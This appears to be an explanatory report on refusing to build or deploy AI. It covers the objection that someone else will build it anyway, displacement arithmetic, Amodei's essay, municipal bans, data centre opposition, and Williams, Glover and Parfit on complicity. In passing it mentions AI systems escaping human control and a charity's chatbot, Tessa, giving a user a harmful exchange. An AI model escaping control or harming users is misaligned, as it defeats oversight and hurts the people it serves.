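# When one actor refuses to build or deploy AI: local refusals, frontier developers and the objection that someone else will do it

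## What does it mean to refuse a technology, and what is the objection that someone else will build it?

Refusing a technology means deciding not to build, sell, deploy, use or work on it. In artificial intelligence, the refuser might be a job applicant who will not let a chatbot write her cover letter, or a company that could train one of the most capable models in the world and chooses not to. A refusal is unilateral when the refuser does not wait for anyone else to refuse too. The usual reply, known as the replaceability objection, is that a unilateral refusal changes nothing because someone else will build or deploy the technology anyway.

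Researchers who study language models also use "refusal" to mean a chatbot declining a user's request on safety grounds. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) distinguishes this from refusal in critical studies of algorithms, where people, often marginalised communities, resist a system and the power behind it. When a town or a company turns down a system, only refusal by people is at issue.

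### The implication not to design

Much academic thinking about refusal comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Studies in the field often end with "implications for design". In 2011 Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, proposed that the field should value just as highly the finding that a technology should not be designed. Designers were moving into healthcare, religion and environmental sustainability, and even studies of failed systems rarely concluded that the technology had been inappropriate in the first place.

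They offered three questions for judging whether a technology is appropriate:

- Would a low-tech or no-tech approach do as well? A "smart" grocery list competes with pencil, paper and a phone call home. Temperature sensors can map the warm and cool spots in a vegetable garden, but so can a neighbour who has gardened there for years, and the neighbour does not need replacing after a wet winter.
- Would the system do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve? Churchgoers in one study were hesitant about a handheld device for taking notes during services, because operating it might disturb the "inner stillness" of worship.
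- Does the system solve the actual problem, or only a version of it that a computer can handle? A carbon calculator will rank a hybrid car above a petrol one. It leaves out the disposal of the hybrid's battery, which is a different sort of damage, and it does little to suggest a bicycle or a bus pass.

Baumer and Silberman had built systems themselves, and one of their closing recommendations is headed "Don't Stop Building". They wanted fewer systems, built where computing suits the situation.

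All three questions compare the world with and without the system, on the assumption that the designer's decision settles whether it gets built. That assumption is fair for a vegetable garden, because nobody else will install sensors if the gardener does without them. Baumer and Silberman never ask in the paper who else might build the system.

Eight years later Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, brought the same concern to machine learning. They described five traps for researchers who try to make automated decisions fair. One is the solutionism trap, the failure to consider that the best answer to a problem may involve no technology. Researchers fall into it easily because they begin with a model, find that it ignores something about its social setting, widen it to include that, and repeat. No step in this process prompts them to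 ask whether the model should exist. Selbst and colleagues argue that widening the model will never be enough when people dispute what fairness means or keep changing their minds about it, or when the setting is too complex to compute.

Their worked example is the pre-trial risk assessment, a score that estimates, among other things, whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Before building one, they argue, researchers should ask whether it is appropriate at all, given the goal of holding fewer people before trial. They should compare it with what judges and court staff already do, and with policies that would make the score unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for defendants facing nonviolent charges. Selbst and colleagues make an exception where the law requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing. They accept that a designer may then go ahead and attend to the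 other four traps. This concession is small, but the rest of this report returns to the reasoning behind it, which is that if a system will exist regardless, the remaining question is how to build it.

People who refuse to build one technology may also build another instead. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) describes how Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, worked with a team that hoped to improve the algorithms that recommend whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that the work would help perpetuate a larger injustice. The team instead built a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

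### Five things a person or organisation can decline

"Refusal" covers several decisions, which different people can make. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, use two terms for organisations: non-development, a decision not to build a proposed system, and abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. Both terms cover more than refusal. A hospital that drops a project because it cannot collect the data has abandoned it without objecting to anything, and Chappidi and Singh find that organisations often make such decisions for reasons other than ethics. Refusal is a decision not to build or use a system because of an objection, and it can come at any of five points.

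| What the refuser declines to do | Who can decline | Who can still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A developer | Another developer with similar knowledge and equipment |
| Sell | A supplier of the system or of a part, such as chips | A rival supplier, if there is one |
| Deploy | A town, school, agency or employer | Other towns, schools, agencies or employers, on their own premises |
| Use | An individual | Everyone else, including institutions that apply AI to that individual |
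| Work on it | An employee, researcher or professional | Whoever takes the job instead |

Refusing to build a technology is different from refusing to deploy it or use it. A company can train a model and never sell it, and a school can turn down software that the vendor still sells to the next district. Individuals who decline to use a system perhaps have the least influence over how others use it. Some of the blind and low-vision job seekers in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) chose not to use AI in their applications because they preferred that employers not screen them with it, but employers could still do so. According to the study, sighted applicants who don't use AI keep full access to application systems, whereas blind applicants may be rejecting tools that never worked properly for them.

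Declining to work on something has the longest professional tradition of the five, or at least the most formal one. After a campaign that began in 2003, the American Institute of Architects told its members in 2020 that they could no longer design execution chambers or cells for long-term solitary confinement. Prospect also reports the main counterargument, that if conscientious architects will not design these rooms, people who care less about human rights will. An institute can answer that by binding all its members at once, which a single architect cannot do.

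### The objection, step by step

AI developers hear the same objection the architects did. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2021), a long survey of the large general-purpose models then coming into wide use, discusses when not to build one. It anticipates the reply that "if we don't build this, someone else will", and that they may well do it worse. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

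1. The harm comes from the system existing or being in use, whoever supplies it.
2. Others are able and willing to supply it.
3. Their choice does not depend on mine.
4. So my refusal prevents nothing.

The conclusion follows only if "able and willing" means able and willing to supply as much of the same thing, just as soon. If others would supply only most of it, or supply it two years later, the refusal prevents something, though maybe not much. People also tend to read too much into the conclusion. It is only about consequences, so it leaves open whether it is wrong to take part in a harm that would happen anyway. It also doesn't give anyone a reason to build unless the objector adds a premise, such as that a careful builder would do less damage than whoever would otherwise build it.

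A village shop shows how to put numbers on this. Suppose it sells 100 boxes of fireworks every New Year, and the owner, tired of burnt hands and frightened dogs, stops. Customers buy 80 boxes from a petrol station down the road, and the rest don't bother. The 80 boxes are displacement: the part of a refused activity that others take up or that moves to another place. The counterfactual effect of the refusal is the difference between what happens if the owner refuses and what would have happened otherwise, which here is 20 fewer boxes. In general, if an actor withholds a quantity *Q* and others replace a share *d* of it, the effect is

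*Q* × (1 − *d*).

The correct figure lies between the 100 boxes the owner credits herself with and the zero her neighbour gives her, on the grounds that people will just go to the petrol station. The replaceability objection in its strict form is that *d* equals 1, and one can try to measure *d*.

In the "they may do it worse" version, suppose each of the shop's boxes does harm *h* and each of the petrol station's does harm *k*. The harm avoided is then *Q* × (*h* − *dk*). With 80 per cent displacement, the owner's refusal increases total harm if the petrol station's fireworks are more than 1.25 times as harmful as hers. With 20 per cent displacement, they would have to be more than five times as harmful. An objector who says that a less scrupulous rival will step in therefore needs to estimate both how much the rival would take over and how much more harm its products would do.

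The most doubtful premise is independence, the idea that others will act the same way whatever the refuser does. The man who runs the petrol station knows that the shop has stopped. He might take that as a reason to stop as well, in which case her refusal removes far more than 20 boxes. He might equally see a gap in the market and start advertising, and the village could end up with more fireworks than before. The Stanford survey argues that when even one company builds the most effective version of an ethically dubious model, it makes it easier for others to follow and puts those that hold back at a competitive disadvantage. If so, companies' choices do depend on what other companies do, and the premise is false at least some of the time.

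### Amodei's version

The best-known recent statement of the objection comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. California's 2025 law SB 53 gives the term a legal definition, which covers entities that "trained or initiated the training" of frontier models, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. A company that trains such a model but declines to release it is therefore still a frontier developer under the law.

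On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Most of it is about the dangers of AI, which he takes to include mass-casualty terrorism and systems that escape human control. Near the end, he explains why he still thinks that stopping AI development, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democratic world stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

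He thinks others are able to build powerful AI because the recipe is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He thinks they are willing because the technology has enormous economic and military value. He offers less on whether anyone could change their minds, saying that there is no meaningful enforcement mechanism and that he does not see how "we could possibly convince them to stop". He may be right, but elsewhere in the essay he faults people who think AI will inevitably seize power for treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof, and his own case against stopping is also mostly an argument from incentives.

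Two other passages are hard to reconcile with the strict form of the objection. Amodei calls it a "no-brainer" for AI companies to take voluntary safety measures and encourage their competitors to follow, so he evidently believes that one company's conduct can affect another's when the sacrifice is modest. He also sees a path to "a slight moderation" in the pace of development. Democratic countries would slow autocracies by a few years by denying them chips and the equipment for making them, and could use the time gained to build more carefully. He expects this refusal to sell to work. On his account, it differs from a refusal to build because the buyers cannot easily get the goods elsewhere. Such a supplier holds a chokepoint, a place in a supply chain with so few substitutes that one refusal is hard to get around.

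"Nearly as fast" also implies a delay. The essay leaves open the factual questions of how long it is and whether anyone could do something useful with it. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Amodei about export controls but criticizes him for ending with a commitment to racing, and doubts that such an adversarial framing leads to good outcomes. That doubt is reasonable if rivals listen to what the head of a leading company says about them.

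Amodei goes further in one sentence, suggesting that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor. This is different from claiming that any one developer is replaceable, although people often make both claims. Someone can believe that a technology will arrive eventually and still think that one company's decision affects when it arrives and who controls it. Legislators do not always separate the two claims. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, identifies the inevitability of AI as a common assumption in them and quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal on the idea of a pause: "I don't think it's going to happen." The study criticizes this assumption for making legislating easier, because nobody has to deal with problems that come from something unstoppable. When the people who could coordinate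 a halt assume that it is impossible, they make it less likely.

The objection that someone else will do it doesn't apply to a village council that bans fireworks in its own park, because the park will be quiet even if people set off the same fireworks a mile away. A town that declines a facial recognition system for its police is in much the same position. Its residents can usually walk down the street without the system scanning their faces, whatever other towns decide. A frontier developer that declines to train a more powerful model makes the same kind of decision and gives up far more, but Amodei and many others argue that it will have protected nobody.

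## Why does refusal work in a town, school or agency, and when does the harm only move?

A town that turns down an AI system refuses as the customer, which makes its refusal hard to get around. A rival vendor may offer the same thing for less, but it has to bring the offer to the same council. Others may be willing to supply the system, but they aren't able to, so the replaceability objection fails at its second premise. Schools and public agencies are in the same position as long as three conditions hold:

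- The refuser controls the place where the harm would occur.
- The harm needs a deployment in that place.
- No other vendor can deploy there without the refuser's consent.

Suppose a company offers a secondary school cameras that measure how closely each pupil is paying attention, and the head teacher turns them down. Her refusal prevents all the harm the cameras would have done to her pupils, such as marking a daydreaming child as a problem, because she controls the classrooms where it would happen and any other camera company would also need her permission. Now suppose she bans chatbots because she doesn't want pupils to hand in essays they didn't write. The ban may do some good during lessons, but it probably won't do much more, because pupils do their homework at home on their own phones, where chatbot companies don't need her permission.

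The "place" can also be a programme that only one body runs. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm in Arkansas that cut home care hours for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. One recipient wrote to ask the state to turn it off and go back to assessment by a person. Three years later, after a court had ruled against the algorithm, the state gave it up. No other company could then keep cutting Arkansans' hours with a similar product, because only the state decides how much care its programme pays for.

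A frontier developer that declines to train a model has no such veto, because other developers don't need its consent.

### From objecting to refusing

The person who wrote to the state of Arkansas could object to the algorithm but couldn't refuse it, because only the state could switch it off. People in that position have to persuade or compel whoever can switch the system off. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 such campaigns, 16 of them outside the United States, against algorithms in hiring, healthcare, policing and other fields. By the time they wrote, organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems. The researchers picked cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct a timeline, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns in general.

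The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in order and not always all six: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Discovery can take a long time. Pittsburgh tested predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them, for over a year before a public report revealed it. Diagnosis means gathering evidence about what the system does. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change the patients' care. Dissemination means publicizing the evidence, and it can work fast. Officials in Oregon decided to drop a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it, although the pilot had run for four years.

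In the dialogue phase, the system's owners answer their critics, sometimes badly. When an Instagram user described a harmful exchange with Tessa, a chatbot belonging to the main US eating disorders charity, the charity's head of communications accused the user of lying. She later withdrew the accusation, and the charity dropped Tessa. In the decision phase, the owner can repair the system, leave it alone or give it up, or a court or legislature can impose a decision. Most of the abandoned systems were given up by their owners' choice. Going to court took far longer and cost more. The legal team for Medicaid recipients in Idaho spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time to get a settlement.

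Johnson and colleagues use the term "death" for what happens after a system is abandoned. Switching a system off prevents future decisions but usually leaves past ones in place. As far as the researchers know, nobody reviewed the job applications that an abandoned hiring algorithm had rejected, or reopened the child welfare cases that Oregon's tool had helped to close. Britain's exam boards were an exception. After protests in 2020, they replaced every A-level grade that an algorithm had assigned with one based on teachers' assessments.

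Refusal is therefore most valuable, and easiest, before an organisation adopts the system. When courts struck down algorithms that decided who was eligible for benefits, officials had to train human assessors quickly because the rest of the programme depended on the software. A stand-alone chatbot is easier to drop because little else depends on it.

Most recorded refusals come late. In October 2025, Chappidi and Singh searched the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 had a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped" in the field that describes the owner's response. They excluded 52 of these, for instance because the owner had only updated the system or had later brought it back, which left 91 abandonments between 2016 and 2025. In 77 of the 91, or 85 per cent, the system was already in use. About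 5 per cent ended as proposals and another 5 per cent as pilots. These figures probably exaggerate how late organisations refuse, because a system that nobody built seldom causes an incident, so an incident database will miss most early refusals.

The database may also exaggerate how often ethics is the reason. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, and discrimination and privacy or security each came up in about half of those. Poor performance and other development problems contributed to roughly a quarter of the 91, and a shortage of money, staff or computing power to only four. Chappidi and Singh then surveyed 28 people who design, build or run AI systems, and their results were very different. The respondents described 12 projects their organisations had abandoned and five they thought their organisations should have abandoned.

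| Factor that contributed | Incident database (91 cases) | Practitioner survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Development problems, including performance | about a quarter | 14 |
| Shortage of resources | 4 | 9 |

Neither group of cases is representative. People add an incident to the database because something has gone wrong in public, and the survey had only 28 volunteers, all from professional networks. Most of the survey cases also had several causes, so an ethical concern may have tipped a decision that was mainly about money, or the reverse. Stated reasons can mislead too. Critics accused Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, of producing misinformation, but when the university withdrew it, its spokesperson's public statement mentioned only the cost of keeping it up, according to Chappidi and Singh. I conclude only that organisations usually have an ethical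 reason, among others, when they stop after a scandal, and seldom have one when they stop quietly.

The reason for a refusal affects how long it lasts. Many of the survey respondents said their organisations would probably return to the abandoned project, given "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". In three cases the organisation had found it cheaper or easier to outsource the work. When an agency buys a system instead of building it, people are still subject to that system.

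### The vendor's other customers

A vendor that loses one customer usually keeps the rest. Palo Alto, California, dropped its contract with PredPol, which sold predictive policing software, but public records requests showed that PredPol still had contracts with dozens of other US cities, many of which had never disclosed them. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and has kept versions of the algorithms going. Johnson and colleagues call this reincarnation. They count a product as abandoned if at least one customer gave it up, so their total of 24 abandoned systems may include some that are still in use elsewhere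 or under another name.

Palo Alto's cancellation mostly didn't move the harm elsewhere, because those dozens of cities would have had PredPol anyway. A company can license the same software to any number of police forces, so a cancelled contract doesn't free up a copy for somebody else. Unless the sales staff replaced Palo Alto with a customer they would otherwise have ignored, the refusal reduced the total by one city. It also made a difference to the people who live in Palo Alto, even though the company carried on.

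Refusals of this kind can accumulate. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, lists Los Angeles, New York and Chicago among the cities whose police shelved some of their predictive systems, and Oakland and Santa Cruz among those that banned predictive policing. Checking whether total use fell would require a yearly count of police forces with such software, including those that don't disclose it. The undisclosed PredPol contracts suggest that this count would be difficult to compile.

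Displacement is more likely when the refused thing can only be in one place at a time. Chappidi and Singh mention that Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued operations in Pittsburgh. A car taken off the road in Tempe can be used in Pittsburgh, and the company still wants the test miles. How much of the risk moved depends on how many more cars, if any, Pittsburgh got than it would have had anyway.

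The law gives vendors little reason to withdraw a product everywhere. All the new policies in Johnson and colleagues' cases banned the use of a technology, not its development. Courts also tended to make the customer pay. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut using an algorithm, and interRAI, which developed the algorithm, paid none of it. Several vendors chose to stop selling facial recognition to the police, but a town's refusal doesn't oblige a vendor to do so.

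### Asking the neighbours to run the search

In a typical police search with facial recognition, an officer submits a suspect's photograph, and software compares it with a database of known faces, such as mugshots, and returns possible matches. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban the technology. Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* that the ban covers the whole city government, not only the police. Other cities quickly followed, including Somerville, Massachusetts, which forbade its employees to use the technology.

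City bans on facial recognition bind the city's own staff, some of them only loosely. For The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), reporters examined 17 bans from the previous couple of years and asked local officials how they worked. Six cities had bans whose wording may let police keep using the technology through state and federal agencies or private companies: Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison in Wisconsin, Alameda in California, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts.

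In San Francisco and Austin, which ban facial recognition, officers repeatedly asked forces in nearby towns to run photographs of suspects through it, according to police documents reviewed by MacMillan (2024) of the *Washington Post*. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition* reports that San Francisco's police made at least five such requests, some to police in neighbouring Daly City and some to a regional intelligence centre that serves many agencies, and that Austin's police made 13 to a neighbouring force. None of San Francisco's requests produced a match. "Police are using it but not saying they are using it," said Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney.

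San Francisco's police have since admitted getting around the ban six times, and they blame two officers for most of it. Secure Justice, an advocacy group, argues in a lawsuit that the problem is more widespread (Biometric Update, *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*).

A local ban prevents a harm only if the harm depends on local deployment. San Francisco's ban on face recognition can prevent cameras on every corner from identifying passers-by, because those cameras would have to operate in the city. But police could still arrest the wrong person because of a false match, since that requires only a photograph from San Francisco and software somewhere else. Daly City's police can buy the software without asking San Francisco, so a neighbouring police department is enough to displace the harm, even without a rival laboratory or a hostile state.

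A police force that neither uses facial recognition software nor asks others to use it can still receive a match. Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches* describes how San Francisco's police sent nearby agencies a surveillance camera picture of a suspect and asked for help finding him or her. The regional intelligence centre ran the picture through its own software and sent back a match. According to a police sergeant, nobody in San Francisco had asked for the search. A city could forbid its officers to act on such a match, but that would not stop another agency from running the search.

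Cities have more power over searches that run on their own data. Zhou (2026), in *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*, reports that an audit of the city's number-plate database found 299 searches, over about a year, that the same regional centre had made on behalf of federal or out-of-state agencies. The police ended the access. They could count the searches and stop them because the plates were in their own database. Requests for face searches go to other people's systems, and reporters found them by reading documents, so the true numbers may well be higher than five, six or 13.

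Even exact numbers would not show how well the bans work, because the share of searches that other agencies replaced depends on how many the officers would have run without a ban, and nobody appears to have estimated that. It seems fairly clear that an officer who has to find a willing colleague in another force will run fewer searches than one who has the software himself. It is less clear what happened to the total number of searches across the region, or whether neighbouring forces bought more capacity because of the extra demand. The Markup found that some people regard the loopholes as a good thing, and a council that wanted its police to have occasional outside help would not call those 13 searches a failure.

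### Data centres that look for another site

A data centre is a building full of computers, and many of the largest new ones are for training and running AI models. Turning one away is an indirect way to refuse AI, but many of the people who do it are objecting to the water it would use, the noise, the light at night and the effect on their electricity bills rather than to AI. A town that controls the land can prevent the noise and light, because nobody can build there without its permission. It has much less control over the computing, which a company can do nearly as well from the next county.

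The effect of a local refusal depends largely on what the local government controls. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a plan to annex 290 acres for Project Blue, a very large data centre. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, had agreed to buy the land from Pima County and wanted it annexed to get city water for cooling. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) noted that the vote might not end the project, since Beale could look at sites outside the city limits.

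Beale didn't have to move, because the land was already outside the city. The purchase agreement had made annexation a condition, but the company said only it could waive that condition, and went ahead. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the new design would cool the computers with air, using a closed loop that consumes no water for industrial cooling. Under the old plan, Beale would have used drinking water for two years and then reclaimed water from an 18-mile pipeline. The company asked Tucson Electric Power for the same amount of electricity as before, and said more of it would now go to cooling and less to computing.

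So the council kept the water, which it controlled, but it didn't control the land, and the data centre went ahead next door with the same demand for power. The site will presumably do somewhat less computing than Beale first intended, a small effect on AI that the council may not have had in mind. By July 2026 construction was under way, and Cree (2026), in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*, reported that a local recycling firm had stopped supplying the building crews with water after a public backlash. The project still continued, and Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, puts the planned completion in 2028.

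The village of Caledonia, Wisconsin, had more success with its own site. In the autumn of 2025 about 40 people spoke against a Microsoft data centre at a planning commission meeting, and the company withdrew. In a statement quoted by Urban Milwaukee, Microsoft also said it would work with the village and county "to identify a site that aligns with community priorities". The withdrawal did not affect Microsoft's projects in nearby Mount Pleasant and Kenosha. According to Gizmodo's *Microsoft backs off new data center after small Wisconsin town backlash*, the one in Mount Pleasant was nearly finished, and the company was calling it the most powerful AI data centre in the world. Caledonia's residents had complained about light pollution, electricity bills and the stability of the grid. Leaving the site empty prevents light pollution there, but it does less about bills and the grid if Microsoft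 builds a few miles away on the same network.

Cases like Caledonia were unusual then but no longer are. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 within months. Several organisations now count the projects these groups stop or delay. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers projects that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the same group's total for 2025, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives its figures for the following quarter. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports the company Relae's count of cancellations, and Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a larger count from the outlet's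 own research service.

| Period | What the tracker counts | Projects | Planned investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | Not given | $156 billion | The Online Citizen |
| January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |
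| July to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion | Heatmap |
| 2026 to early October | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion | Heatmap |

The rows don't form a single series. The first three include delayed projects, which may still go ahead. The two estimates for July to September differ by a factor of two. Heatmap says its figures are larger than other estimates but probably still too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost. Relae counted 16 projects, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans stopped four and developers withdrew five. Opposition clearly works at individual sites. By Heatmap's count, about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were cancelled.

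Nobody seems to have counted how many of the cancelled projects were built somewhere else, so the $260 billion of cancellations could have reduced total building by anything from nothing to the full amount. Total spending, which Heatmap expects to exceed $800 billion in 2026 for the largest technology companies, doesn't help much. It might be high because refused projects move to new sites, but it might also have been higher still if nobody had refused.

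Counting how many blocked data centres move elsewhere would be hard, partly because the company that builds a data centre is often not the one that will use it. Beale is the developer of Project Blue, but a 2023 county memo named Amazon Web Services as the eventual user. If Tucson had stopped the project entirely, Amazon could have rented space from another developer in another state, and a tracker that follows Beale would have recorded a cancellation but no relocation. Researchers would have to track demand for computing instead of building plans, and companies rarely publish that demand site by site.

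Moving also takes time and money. A company presumably picked its first site because it was cheaper or quicker to connect to the grid, so its second choice will be worse in some way. A refusal that only moves a data centre may therefore still delay it. The trackers don't measure the length of that delay, which is the more useful figure for anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly.

Developers have fewer and fewer places to move to. On election day in November 2026, voters in dozens of American cities approved limits or bans on data centres, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). Earlier that year, legislators in 14 states had proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine's fell one vote short in its House. New York has since started one for new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). A statewide rule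 prevents developers from building just outside the city limits, as Beale did in Pima County, but a developer that wants to be near New York can still try Pennsylvania.

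## Is it wrong to take part if someone else would do it anyway?

A council that turns away a data centre may not prevent it, but the council takes no part in building it. Philosophers disagree about whether that matters morally if the harm happens anyway. Much of the debate goes back to a thought experiment about a chemist who needs a job.

### George and the keener rival

In *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from his 1973 critique, Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that George's refusal won't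 close the laboratory. The post will instead go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

Under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall, George should take the job because his family gains and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams doubts that this is the right answer, and he objects to how utilitarians reach it. They treat George's work and the rival's work as two ways of producing an outcome, so if George refuses, he is as responsible for what the rival does as for what he does himself. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of course notes, calls this doctrine negative responsibility. Williams thinks that each person is specially responsible for his own acts, and he connects this idea with integrity. If George has to drop his opposition to chemical weapons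 whenever someone keener would do the work, it is hard to see in what sense he opposed them.

A utilitarian could try to reach Williams's conclusion by counting side effects, such as George's guilt or the example he would set. Williams rejects this argument. By utilitarian standards George would have done nothing wrong in taking the job, so his guilt would be irrational and should carry little or no weight. His example would also have little effect, because hardly anyone is watching him and other chemists have probably already made up their minds.

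Williams's companion case suggests that integrity should be weighed against other people's interests, although he is sometimes remembered as saying that integrity always wins. Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, finds a captain about to have twenty captives shot. If Jim shoots one of them himself, the captain will free the other nineteen. Williams allows that someone might conclude that Jim should shoot, and he objects mainly to the idea that this is obvious. He does not say how much weight integrity should get.

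### A hundred bandits and a hundred bowls of beans

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003), Jonathan Glover defends a consequentialist answer, one that judges acts only by their consequences, as utilitarianism does. He begins by observing that somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or as a torturer for the secret police, so if "someone else would do it anyway" excuses the weapons chemist, it seems to excuse the killer and the torturer too.

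He then separates two claims that people tend to confuse: that an act makes only a tiny difference, and that it makes none. To test the claim about tiny differences, he imagines a village where 100 unarmed people are sitting down to lunch. A hundred hungry bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's bowl at gunpoint. The next week they want to do it again, but some of them have moral doubts. One bandit reasons that each bowl contains 100 beans and nobody would notice losing one, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. The bandits leave with a full lunch each and no more doubts, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

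Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility. If a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable loss, each counts as a hundredth of it. In the bandit example, each bandit has taken 100 beans, enough for one lunch, and it doesn't matter how many bowls they came from. The principle also covers someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage and lengthens everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. It doesn't cover an unneeded vote in an election, because an election has a sharp threshold and a candidate who wins by 500 votes is no more elected than one who wins by a single vote.

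The principle doesn't cover George either. There is one job, and whoever takes it does all the work, so he and his rival aren't each taking a bean. If the rival would do only some of what George would have done, the remainder is a real difference, as it was for the fireworks shop, but if the rival would do all of it, there is no difference to divide.

When a person who refuses would be completely replaced, Glover relies on side effects, which he takes more seriously than Williams does. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for useful research, whereas the other applicants probably weren't choosing jobs by their usefulness. A refusal on principle may also slightly change colleagues' views of such work, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly must keep up a deception for years, and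 Glover doubts that people can confine that sort of dishonesty to their work. He also describes spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others do it next, as when people abandon a currency because others are doing so. The job-market evidence bears on how large these effects are.

Sometimes no side effects count against taking part. Glover imagines a scientist with a large family, no influence on anybody and almost no chance of other work, and accepts that for him the excuse that someone else would do it anyway may succeed. Glover considers a reply from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that one should let the evil come into the world but not through oneself. He rejects it because other people usually bear the harm when someone keeps their own hands clean. He thinks the reply appeals to us because we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire a man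 for being unable to shoot a captive and still think that he should have done it.

Glover finally concludes that even when the excuse is valid, it may be better not to say so publicly. Most people reason in their own favour, and if an excuse is good in a few cases, they will soon use it in many others. This worry is sensible, because anybody can use the defence without evidence.

### Two developers and one harm

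In the examples so far, one person takes a job that someone else would otherwise have taken. Sometimes both people act. Suppose two software developers, A and B, each write a program that breaks the security of the same bank. Either program alone is enough for thieves to empty 1,000 accounts, and having both doesn't let them empty any more.

| Accounts emptied | B publishes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
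| A publishes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A holds back | 1,000 | 0 |

Developers A and B both publish their programs, and thieves empty 1,000 people's accounts. Each developer can truthfully say that the thieves would have emptied the same accounts without its program. Anyone who judges each act only by the difference it made has to conclude that neither developer did anything wrong, even though those people lost their savings.

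Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this sort of conclusion absurd. In his example, from the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. He argues that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. Even if an act harms nobody by itself, it can be wrong because it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. The two developers together rob the bank's customers, just as the two gunmen together kill their victim.

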